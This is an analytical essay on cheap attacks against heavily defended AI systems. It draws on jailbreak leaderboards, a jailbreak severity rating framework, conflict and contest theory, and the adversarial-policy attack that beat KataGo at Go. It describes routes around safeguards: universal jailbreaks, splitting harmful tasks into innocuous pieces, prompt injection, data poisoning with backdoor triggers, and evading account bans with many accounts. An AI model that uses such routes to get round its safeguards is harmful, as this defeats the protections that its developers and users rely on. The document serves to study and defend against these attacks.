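# Low-effort attacks on heavily defended AI systems

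## What counts as a low-effort attack on a well-defended AI system

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against the safeguards of four leading AI models. The attacks broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but none broke those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

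A low-effort attack on a well-defended AI system is an attempt by someone with few resources to make the system do what its maker has worked hard to prevent, or to reach something its maker has worked hard to protect. Targets include Go programs, driverless taxis, phishing filters, chatbots and the companies that build chatbots. "Well-defended" refers to the money, staff, testing and other resources the defender has put in, whether or not the protection works. An attack on a product that nobody tried to secure does not count, however little effort it takes.

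Security researchers start from a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what they want. The same attack can be trivial for an employee with a password and impossible for a stranger, so calling an attack "low-effort" means little without a threat model.

### The parts of an attacker's effort

Attacker effort consists of money, time, skill, queries and access, and an attack can require little of one but a lot of another. In attacks on chatbots, the money goes mostly to the fees that companies charge for running their models. The time needed ranges from minutes to months. Some components of the attacks that worked in FAR.AI's test came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI estimates a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

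Skill can be divided into expertise in the field of the attack, such as hacking, and expertise in handling language models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made this distinction in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published in July 2026. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests its developer meant it to refuse. A person can have one kind of expertise without the other. A test by FAR.AI gives some idea of how much skill at building jailbreaks helps. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or hacking. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), random search with no human steering found 63 of them on Grok and 18 on Gemini, and expert composition of the attacks raised the counts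 to 385 and 231. Neither method found any on Claude or GPT, so in this test expertise helped only on the models where random search had already succeeded.

Queries are the attempts an attacker sends to the system. They matter because chatbots do not answer the same way every time. In *Explained* (*Business Standard*, November 2026), Kumari reports Microsoft's warning that a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone repeats or modifies it. If each try has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, and about an 87 per cent chance in 200.

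An attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its goal, is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched in December, gives that number for prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that an AI system reads. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Neither figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and an attacker who makes more than 15 attempts could exceed both.

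Access is the position the attacker works from. The lowest level is the chat window that anyone can open. The higher levels are paid developer accounts, accounts with special permissions, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a foothold inside the company's network. A trick that is easy to type may still require an account that few people hold.

Each part of effort applies both to finding an attack and to using it. Discovery effort is what it takes to find the attack the first time, including research and failed attempts. Deployment effort is what it takes to use the attack once it is known. Experts may spend months developing an attack that a later user copies and runs for a few dollars. Anthropic's draft makes the same division. One score applies once the attacker has the recipe, and another covers how easily the attacker can get it. A technique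 that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero for discoverability. If someone publishes it, that score rises to the maximum, even though the attack is the same.

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover only part of the cost of discovering a jailbreak. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which recombines more than 60 publicly documented techniques. An attacker starting from nothing would first have to build a similar toolkit. The search isn't needed at all if the attacker copies a finished jailbreak.

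### The layers of a defended system

Companies that run the most capable models rarely trust a single barrier. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that members of the Forum, an industry body, use or are researching, both in the model and in the system around it, and documents their known limitations. With the company's own computer security added, the usual layers are these:

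- The model's own training: developers teach the model to recognise harmful requests and decline them.
- Safeguard classifiers: separate models check a chatbot's inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful.
- Account monitoring and bans: the company reviews how customers use the model and closes accounts that misuse it.
- Restricted access: the company reserves its riskiest models or functions for people it has vetted.
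- Ordinary computer security: passwords, permissions and software updates keep outsiders away from the company's code, data and models.

These layers cost the defender money and also block some honest users. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to sort requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It also sets a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin makes attacks harder but turns away more honest users, so a company that wants customers cannot widen it indefinitely.

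The layers do not cover everything, so a system can be heavily defended against one use but only lightly defended against a related one. Anthropic leaves fraud and scams that involve no malware outside the scope of these particular classifiers. It says that separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope topics and that others are not considered harmful.

### Through, around and upstream

An attack that goes through the defended component has to defeat its safeguards. The standard example is a jailbreak that gets a model to answer a forbidden question and gets the answer past the classifier. The effort required depends directly on how good the safeguards are. FAR.AI estimated the effort for this kind of attack.

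An indirect attack reaches the same goal by going around the component instead of defeating it. A person can break a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent, so that none of them triggers a safeguard. Someone can use a stolen or borrowed login to open a model that the company had restricted. An outsider who reaches a company's code, as three researchers did at OpenAI in July 2026, can do damage without getting a chatbot to answer a harmful question. An attacker can also move to another company's weaker model, which security researchers call displacement. FAR.AI expects this of anyone blocked by a strong safeguard.

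Upstream attacks happen before the defended component exists or before it reaches the defender. The attacker may add material to a model's training data to change the model's behaviour, which is called data poisoning, or compromise a supplier whose software or staff the defender relies on. One possible result is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A classifier that inspects conversations has little to detect until someone uses the trigger.

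Some attacks combine these routes. Prompt injection reaches the system through a web page or an email that it reads on its user's behalf, but it must still overcome whatever training the model has had to ignore instructions planted there. The distinction between routes remains useful, because defending one does not make the others harder to use. A better classifier, for example, makes jailbreaking harder but does not make it harder to steal a password. Microsoft's advice follows from this. As Kumari summarises it, companies should assume that attackers can manipulate the model, limit what it can access, and require human approval for sensitive actions.

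### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released Version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum meant it as a common scale for successful jailbreaks in cybersecurity, comparable to the CVSS scores that security teams use for software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Assessors give a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Two of them, capability gain and capability scope, measure severity, and the other two, both "ease" scores, measure likelihood.

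| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on what existing models or tools can already do | The model attacks about as capably as one with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and does not adapt to others | Works without redesign across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack task |
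| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, elevated access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain sets both the minimum and maximum rating. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but ordinary measures, such as platform policies and standard security ratings, should deal with it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak gains its user nothing unless the model's version is better than the one for sale.

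The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's July draft, which Tom's Hardware calls strikingly similar, gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects the flaw, and under Anthropic's rules a zero for capability gain ends the scoring.

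The two ease scores are therefore more informative than the final rating for judging effort. They measure how easy an attack is to deploy and to discover, so a high score means low effort. A jailbreak that any novice can look up and run may still rate low overall because it offers nothing new. Even the ease scores leave out detail, since a zero for discovery can mean that finding the jailbreak takes a lot of money, a privileged account or many servers, and these obstacles stop different people. The framework also covers only jailbreaks, so it has no score for a stolen login or a poisoned dataset.

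### Why the evidence is lopsided

One successful attack proves that a system can be broken and refutes the claim that it is secure. No number of failed attacks proves that a system is secure, because that claim covers every input an attacker might try, including inputs nobody has thought of yet. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, writes that attack claims need only be existential, while defence claims are "implicitly universal".

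FAR.AI's testers ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against each model and found no universal jailbreak on two of them. If the attacks were independent draws from the toolkit, then at 95 per cent confidence, as many as 0.3 per cent of the toolkit's combinations could still work on those two models. At that rate, 1,000 attacks would all fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). The calculation does not cover attacks outside the toolkit. FAR.AI therefore calls its result "not a certificate of safety".

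Researchers also hold claims about defences to a stricter standard of testing than claims about attacks. An attack paper can report success against one version of one model in favourable conditions. Zhang cites attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates a model sends out during training. These attacks are often strongest in the easy case where each update comes from a single example. A defence has to work across many models and against adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with that defence in mind, without making the product noticeably worse.

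Zhang also counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research and found 644 distinct attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among 15 further surveys that allowed a comparison, the average ratio was 2.15. The ratio from the 16 reviews depends heavily on which reviews are included. In Zhang's figures for each review, which include duplicates, the ratio is 1.4, but it falls to 1.1 without one review of black-box attacks and rises to 1.9 without one on certified defences. Citations in reviews are also an indirect measure of what a field produces. Zhang concedes that a young field may need to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, though the gap widened from 2017 to 2022, as the field grew. The argument about unequal standards of proof does not depend on the count.

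Much of the missing evidence would favour defenders. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, and FAR.AI's leaderboard is unusual in reporting searches that found nothing. Companies have little reason to describe their protections in detail, so working defences can go unrecorded. Gray Swan, which sells security testing, notes that much of the leading laboratories' own test data stays private. Some successful attacks also go unreported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who discover jailbreaks lack a safe and reliable way to report them to companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has a stake in the matter. The month before, Anthropic had opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which answers the complaint for one kind of jailbreak on one model.

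Many known cases come from red-teaming, in which people are authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan alone draws on a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. Red-teamers can work openly and write up what they find, and some have privileged accounts that an ordinary attacker would struggle to get. Their successes show that an attack is possible, but a criminal might need more or less effort than they report. Criminals have good reason to keep quiet about low-effort attacks that work, and their failed attempts leave little public trace, so the known cases cannot show what share of real attempts succeed.

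## What theories of conflict between unequal sides predict

Political scientists have tried since the 1970s to explain why powerful states lose wars to much weaker opponents. Mathematicians and economists have studied a related problem for longer, which is how two sides should divide limited resources among several places worth fighting over. Most of this work concerns armies, flood barriers or bank fraud, but it is relevant to attacks on AI systems because it predicts where a weak side strikes, when it succeeds and how the strong side reacts.

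In most of the wars studied, the strong side attacks and the weak side resists. When the target is an AI system, the weak side is the attacker, so an explanation that depends on who invaded whom doesn't apply.

### Unequal stakes and the stronger side's will

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and lost. The United States later sent half a million troops and also withdrew. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, tried to explain such defeats, which were puzzling because industrial countries had quickly won similar wars in the colonial era with far smaller forces.

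He argues that because the insurgents cannot invade the stronger country, its government can raise more troops however many battles they win. The war therefore ends in their favour only if that government decides to stop. For people under occupation the war is total and takes priority over everything else, while for the outside power it is limited and has to compete with other uses of money, soldiers and political attention. If victory does not come quickly, losses and spending build up, groups at home ask why they should bear them, and the dispute over the war becomes a further burden. Eventually the government gives in, even though its army has not been defeated.

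In Mack's examples, military results differed from political ones. The battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 per cent of French forces in Indochina, but the defeat destroyed the French government's ability to continue the war. In the Tet offensive of 1968, the Vietnamese insurgents did badly by body count, yet the offensive turned American politics against the war. In Algeria, the French army crushed the rebel network in the capital, partly through torture. The torture helped create opposition in France, which gave up the war within four years.

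The weaker side therefore gains by provoking a reaction. Mack writes that insurgents must strategically aim to provoke the external power into escalating. Dead soldiers and wrecked equipment matter strategically only when they lead to political and psychological harm at home. He also describes a dilemma about deployment, taken from Mao Zedong and the Vietnamese general Giap. An army that spreads out to control territory is thin enough to attack anywhere, but if it concentrates, it leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops eases the problem on the ground but makes the war more expensive at home.

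Mack accepted that the stronger side sometimes wins. The Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when it believed its own security was at stake. Settlers who expect to lose everything under a new government also fight harder than a distant home government does. Mack doubted any model could cover all the cases, and he thought there were too few for statistical tests. Most of his evidence comes from wars the weaker side won, so it can't show how often costs and divisions build up without leading to withdrawal.

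The part of the argument about survival fits AI systems badly, because someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot is rarely fighting for survival and the company may well have more at stake. The part about limited commitment fits better. A company could end all misuse of a model by switching it off, much as a state could in principle mobilise its whole population, but it also wants to sell the model. An attacker who cannot beat the safeguards may still push the company into measures that annoy customers, delay products or divert staff.

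### Direct and indirect strategies

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, accepted that political pressure can make a strong state quit, but he doubted that relative power determines how much each side cares. For example, Britain went to war against two tiny Boer republics in 1899 because it had concluded that its empire depended on the sea route to India around the Cape. He also argued that unequal stakes do not explain why some unequal wars end quickly and others drag on, or why weak sides have won more often over time, since that comparison holds the imbalance of power constant.

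Arreguín-Toft's own explanation depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the opponent's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, while an indirect strategy aims to destroy its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, which inflicts losses while avoiding pitched battles. The strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, which includes attacks on civilians and some bombing campaigns.

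When both sides use the same approach, the strong side should win quickly because nothing deflects its advantage. For example, when two conventional armies meet in battle, the larger one destroys the smaller. Likewise, a strong side that uses barbarism against guerrillas attacks the population that feeds and hides them. When the approaches differ, the weak side should win because the war takes longer than the strong side expected. Leaders who promised a fast victory must then escalate or look incompetent, and either creates pressure to end the war.

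The Vietnam War contained several of these pairings at once. North Vietnamese regular units lost so consistently to American units in open battle that the leadership studied the results and moved more of its resources into the guerrilla campaign. The United States bombed the North to break its will, but the North responded with a conventional air defence and did not change its war aims.

To test the idea, Arreguín-Toft examined wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the strong side's figure, to allow for its other commitments, and counted a war as asymmetric if the ratio was still at least five to one. Weak sides won 24 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach and 63 per cent of those in which the approaches differed. Wars lasted 2.69 years on average when the approaches were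 the same and 4.86 years when they differed, which is consistent with the argument about delay.

An indirect attack on a computer system differs from the kind Arreguín-Toft describes because it goes around the defended component, whether or not it wears down anyone's will. He would not call logging in with a stolen password an attack on the defender's will, so his 63 per cent does not estimate how often attackers succeed by going around a safeguard. A more general idea does carry over: resources count for most when the weak side agrees to fight where the strong side has put them.

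### Weaknesses in the war data

The 63 per cent figure is also based on very few wars. A reading note from the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces a table from Arreguín-Toft's later book, which extends the period to 2003 and lists 151 same-approach wars but only 22 opposite-approach ones. Weak sides won 14 of the 22, a share with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 43 to 80 per cent. The table also implies that weak sides won about 35 of the same-approach wars, so around seven in ten weak-side victories came in wars that the theory predicts the strong side will win.

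The coding required several debatable choices. In 39 wars at least one side changed strategy or used several at once, and Arreguín-Toft coded each of these wars as a single entry. He classed the South African War of 1899–1902 by its last phase, in which the British used concentration camps against Boer guerrillas, so it counts as a same-approach win for the strong side. He argues that this simplification makes the test harder for his theory. When he scored each phase separately, weak sides won 78 per cent of opposite-approach interactions and 23 per cent of same-approach ones, a wider gap than under the single-entry coding.

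Two other classification rules may favor the theory. The first counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. Wars in which the two sides take opposite approaches last longer, so they have more chance of ending in stalemate or being unfinished. The second rule, for bombing, is partly circular because failure helps determine the label that is supposed to predict failure. A campaign that accepted civilian deaths counted as barbarism if it continued after damage assessments had cast doubt on whether it was working.

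Combatants also don't choose strategies at random. A group with forests to hide in and a friendly population is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, and those advantages could help it win whatever strategy it used. Arreguín-Toft acknowledged that even perfect data would establish only a correlation, and he relied on case histories for the causal argument.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, object that his list combines four types of conflict in which victory and defeat may have different causes. They collected 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, all involving guerrilla warfare. Great powers won about 81 per cent of those before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. Since the weak side used guerrilla warfare throughout, a change in its strategy cannot explain the fall. Lyall and Wilson attribute it mainly to mechanisation. Older armies took their food and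 fodder from local people, often by force, and learned from them who the insurgents were. Armies that rely on vehicles and long supply lines have less contact with local people, so they know less about who the insurgents are.

The two explanations overlap, because Arreguín-Toft also thinks that strong states built forces for large tank battles and then sent them against guerrillas. But mechanisation suggests a more specific weakness, which is that equipment that protects soldiers in battle can cut them off from information they need. A computer security team could face a similar trade-off if it automates its monitoring and has fewer people looking at unusual cases.

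*War Aims and War Outcomes* (Sullivan 2007) relates a strong state's chance of winning to what it wants from the war. Seizing territory depends mostly on military strength, while making an opponent change its behaviour depends more on the opponent's resolve. Resolve is harder to estimate beforehand, so Sullivan argues that strong states seeking to change behaviour are more likely to underestimate what winning will require. AI companies have a similar difficulty, since they know what they have spent on safeguards but can only guess how long an attacker will keep trying.

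### Dividing a defence among many fronts

The formal models leave out politics and describe how the arrangement of forces affects the result. The French mathematician Émile Borel posed an early version of the problem in 1921. In the game, now called Colonel Blotto, two commanders secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Gross and Wagner solved several versions in a 1950 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Roberson worked out the results for unequal forces on three or more battlefields in *The Colonel Blotto Game* (2006).

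Unless one side is overwhelmingly stronger, neither can safely use a fixed division of its forces, because an opponent who knew the division could send slightly more to some battlefields and nothing to the rest. Both sides therefore randomise. In Roberson's solution for *n* battlefields, the weaker side has a fraction *r* of the stronger side's forces. If *r* is at least 2/*n*, the weaker side wins an average fraction *r*/2 of the battlefields. With ten battlefields and a quarter of the stronger side's forces, it has a 75 per cent chance of sending nothing to any given battlefield, concentrates its forces on the others, and wins an average of 1.25 battlefields. If *r* is below 1/*n*, it wins nothing, because the stronger side can send more than the weaker side's whole force to every battlefield.

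An attacker on a computer system may need to win only one battlefield in eight, which would not be enough to win most wars. The game also shows that it helps to keep a defence unpredictable. A chatbot's defender loses some of this advantage because anyone can send the chatbot thousands of questions and learn which ones it refuses.

In Blotto the larger force on a battlefield always wins. Luck affects many real defences, so economists often use a different rule, associated with Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If the attacker puts effort *a* into a front and the defender puts in *d*, the attacker wins that front with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). Suppose the attacker puts all 5 of its units into one front, and the defender has 100.

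| How the defender arranges 100 units | Defence where the attacker strikes | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the only front | 100 | 5/105 = 4.8% |
| Equal shares on ten fronts | 10 | 5/15 = 33% |
| One front left with 0.5, the rest elsewhere | 0.5 | 5/5.5 = 91% |

The defender has twenty times the attacker's resources in every row. In the last row, 99.5 of the defender's units do nothing to stop this attack, and doubling those 99.5 would not help. The defender would need 100 units on each of ten fronts, or 1,000 in all, to hold the attacker to 4.8 per cent wherever it struck.

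Under Blotto's rule, the even spread stops the attack completely, because every front has 10 units against the attacker's 5. Under the ratio rule, the attacker still has a one-in-three chance. The attacker can do slightly better by putting half a unit on each of the ten fronts, which gives a 4.8 per cent chance on each and about a 39 per cent chance of winning at least one. Under both rules, the attacker is certain or almost certain to win on the neglected front. The rules therefore support attacking the least defended front more strongly than they support any particular success rate. The units are also an abstraction that can't be measured from a company's accounts.

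A "front" in this model is a route that is enough by itself for an attack to succeed, so adding one helps the attacker. Adding a layer that an attacker must pass in addition to the others helps the defender. If a chatbot's training stops 90 per cent of harmful requests and a safeguard classifier independently stops 90 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent get through. Layers help less if the same trick defeats several of them, because their failures are then no longer independent.

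### Weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, distinguished three ways that individual contributions can combine to protect a group. In the ordinary case, they add up. In a weakest-link problem, the protection everyone gets equals the smallest contribution, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). His example is Anarchia, a low, round island where each citizen builds the stretch of sea wall that borders his own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. In a best-shot problem, only the largest contribution counts, max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit destroys it.

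*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies the same distinctions to computer systems. Each person who maintains part of a system weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of their own effort. When efforts add up, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work and the others rely on that person. When security depends on the weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant, so the person with the lowest ratio determines how secure the whole system is. Adding participants makes a system more reliable when efforts add up and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link.

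Varian's result concerns incentives as well as technology. A company with a lot to lose may depend on a contractor with little to lose, and the company's own spending does not change the contractor's incentive to be careful. The company can change that incentive through contracts, inspections or penalties, or it can limit what the contractor can access.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model a contest between a weakest-link defender, who must hold every front, and a best-shot attacker, who needs to win only one. They find that when there are many fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each front. They also find that the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

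The ratio rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides, and each chooses the spending that maximises its own expected gain.

- With one front, each side spends 25. The defender holds the front half the time, which is worth 50, and comes out 25 ahead.
- With two fronts, each side spends 12.5 on each front. The defender holds both only a quarter of the time, which is worth 25, and it has spent 25. It gains nothing.
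- With three fronts, the same reasoning has each side spend 6.25 per front. The defender holds all three one time in eight, which is worth 12.5, but has spent 18.75. It would be better off giving up.

The defender gives up some of the time and fights the rest. If the attacker could count on the defender giving up every time, the attacker would commit almost no resources, and defending would be worthwhile again. Leaving something unprotected is not necessarily a miscalculation, because full protection may take more resources than it is worth.

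The calculation assumes that both sides have the same prize at stake, that a loss on any front is fatal to the defender, and that the attacker can try every front without risk. An AI company can change some of these conditions by closing routes of attack and by dividing its systems so that a break-in at one point exposes little. It can also punish failed attempts, which changes the value of trying again.

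### The value of repeated attempts

An attacker who loses nothing by failing can keep trying. If each independent try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is about 95 per cent. Software can make those 300 tries unattended.

Now suppose that every failed attempt carries a 5 per cent risk that the company bans the account. On each try the attacker succeeds with probability 0.01 and is banned with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that success comes before the ban is

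0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.17.

One account therefore succeeds only about 17 per cent of the time, no matter how long its owner keeps trying. It lasts about 17 tries on average before either event ends the sequence.

The risk of a ban reduces the attacker's chance of success here far more than a considerably better safeguard would. Halving the success rate of each try to 0.5 per cent, with no bans, would still leave the attacker a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. The 5 per cent ban risk reduces the attacker's chance to 17 per cent without making the model any better at refusing.

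An attacker can respond by opening more accounts. If the company can't link them, seventeen accounts bring the chance of at least one success back to about 95 per cent. The cost of the attack then depends on the price of an account, which may be free if the service requires only an email address and expensive if it checks identity documents. Bans don't stop someone who runs a downloaded model privately, and they also affect honest users whose requests look suspicious.

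Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If a safeguard blocks a whole family of prompts, the three-hundredth variation may fail for the same reason as the first, and the overall chance of success will stay well below 95 per cent. But an attacker who learns from refusals can raise the success rate over repeated attempts. This is one reason a defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks and badly against adaptive ones.

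### Why many possible attacks stay rare

Weakest-link reasoning implies that most internet users should already have lost their savings, because their passwords are poor. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011), two Microsoft researchers, asked why this has not happened. They answered that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average, and an attack can be unprofitable on average even if it would work on a particular victim.

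They give the example of a bank customer whose password is her dog's name. Anyone who knows the name can empty the account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the thefts would bring in. If the research costs $1 per person, one person in a thousand has such a password, and a successful theft brings in $500, the criminal takes in only 50 cents for every dollar spent. Some accounts are worth robbing, but the criminal can't identify them cheaply enough.

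An attack may also fail commercially because the average victim has little to take, because too many criminals compete for the same victims, or because an easier crime pays better. The last reason implies that a defender can displace profit-seeking attackers without making its system secure, by making it less profitable to attack than someone else's.

This argument is the main challenge to the pessimistic predictions of the weakest-link models, and which is right depends on who the attacker is. A criminal who will take money from anyone faces the average level of defence across all possible victims, while someone who wants one company's secrets faces that company's weakest point. Researchers who want to publish, people who enjoy the challenge and governments also do not need to earn back their costs in money.

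The argument also depends on current prices. If software could find a million dogs' names for a cent each, the unprofitable theft in the example would return $50 for every dollar spent. A well-known attack can become common simply because someone automates the expensive step.

### When more investment favours the defender

Both sides in a conflict usually increase their efforts over time. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines which side benefits when both do so. In simple models of land invasion and of attacks on software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

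In one invasion model, the outcome depends on the length of the border. When both armies are tiny, the defender leaves most of it unguarded, and a slightly larger invading force can find a gap. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

In a simple model of software security, a program has ten flaws. The defender and the attacker search independently, and each finds any given flaw with the same probability *q*. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker needs a flaw that only the attacker has found. The chance of this is *q*(1 − *q*) for a single flaw and 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))¹⁰ for at least one of the ten. When both search carelessly, with *q* at 5 per cent, the attacker succeeds 39 per cent of the time. When *q* is 50 per cent, the attacker succeeds 94 per cent of the time. When both search almost exhaustively, with *q* at 99 per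 cent, the attacker succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time, because the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker finds.

The defender's later advantage depends on the number of flaws being limited and on repairs working. It disappears if updates add new flaws as fast as the defender removes old ones. Chatbots may be a harder case than ordinary programs, because the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited and training a model to refuse one phrasing may leave others open. Even a complete repair of the software does not protect against a careless contractor. The theory also doesn't specify when, or at what level of spending, the advantage shifts, so it is compatible with an attacker succeeding at one level of investment and failing a few years later.

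### Predictions for attacks on AI systems

Together, the theories support six predictions about low-effort attacks on well-defended AI systems. The details of a case can fit or contradict each one.

1. **Successful attacks mostly avoid the strongest part of the defence.** The attacker finds an unusual input, a neglected route or a supplier with less to lose than the main defender. Cheap attacks that repeatedly defeat the most heavily defended component on its own terms would count against this.

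2. **Strengthening one part displaces attackers.** After a defender repairs the part that failed, later attacks should move to another route or to a less protected company. If attacks on the repaired part stop and nothing increases elsewhere, the repair has deterred attackers instead of moving them.

3. **Penalties for failure matter more than small improvements in refusal.** Attacks that need many attempts should succeed where attempts are cheap and anonymous. They should become much harder where a failed attempt can cost the attacker an account, a job or access to the system, even if the chance of success on each try stays the same.

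4. **The defender's reaction often costs more than the attack's direct damage.** Reactions include withdrawing a product, blocking more honest users and pausing other work. This prediction fails in cases where the direct damage is larger than the cost of responding, or where the defender makes a cheap repair and carries on.

5. **Attacks that do not pay remain rare outside research.** Criminals should leave many demonstrated attacks alone and use those that they can repeat cheaply against many victims. A widespread criminal attack that loses money would contradict this. A single attack by someone seeking publicity or secrets would not.

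6. **Sustained investment eventually favours the defender where weaknesses are limited in number and repairs last.** Early spending may bring little improvement, or even coincide with more successful attacks. Where new weaknesses keep appearing as fast as the defender repairs old ones, cheap attacks should continue to work despite large increases in spending.

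## Amateur Go players against superhuman programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest freely available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. For each position, its neural network gives every possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. A search then follows the promising moves several turns ahead, runs the network on the positions it reaches and uses the results to pick a move. Each step of the search is called a visit, so more visits per move means more computation. KataGo learned from about 57 million games against itself, and with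 more than about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

Go should favour the defender, because an attacker can only make legal moves and KataGo faced an opponent that was trying to win in every training game. The first attacks exposed a flaw in a strong program but didn't defeat any security measure, because Wu had worked on playing strength rather than resistance to attack. The later attacks are a better test of defence, because by then Wu was training KataGo to resist them.

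### Training a program to beat one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. In their threat model, the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but not the weights. The network is also frozen, so it does not learn from its losses.

The adversary played repeatedly against this frozen copy, called the victim, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. It started with random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger version or gave the victim more search.

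The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere that could not survive. KataGo's network rated the game as won and passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Human players would normally agree to remove the hopeless stones before counting, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, the territory around those stones did not count for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took only 0.13 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass until passing no longer affected the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

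They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack, which also worked on the original KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 58 to 83 per cent. More search clearly helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits at the last point where it could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five.

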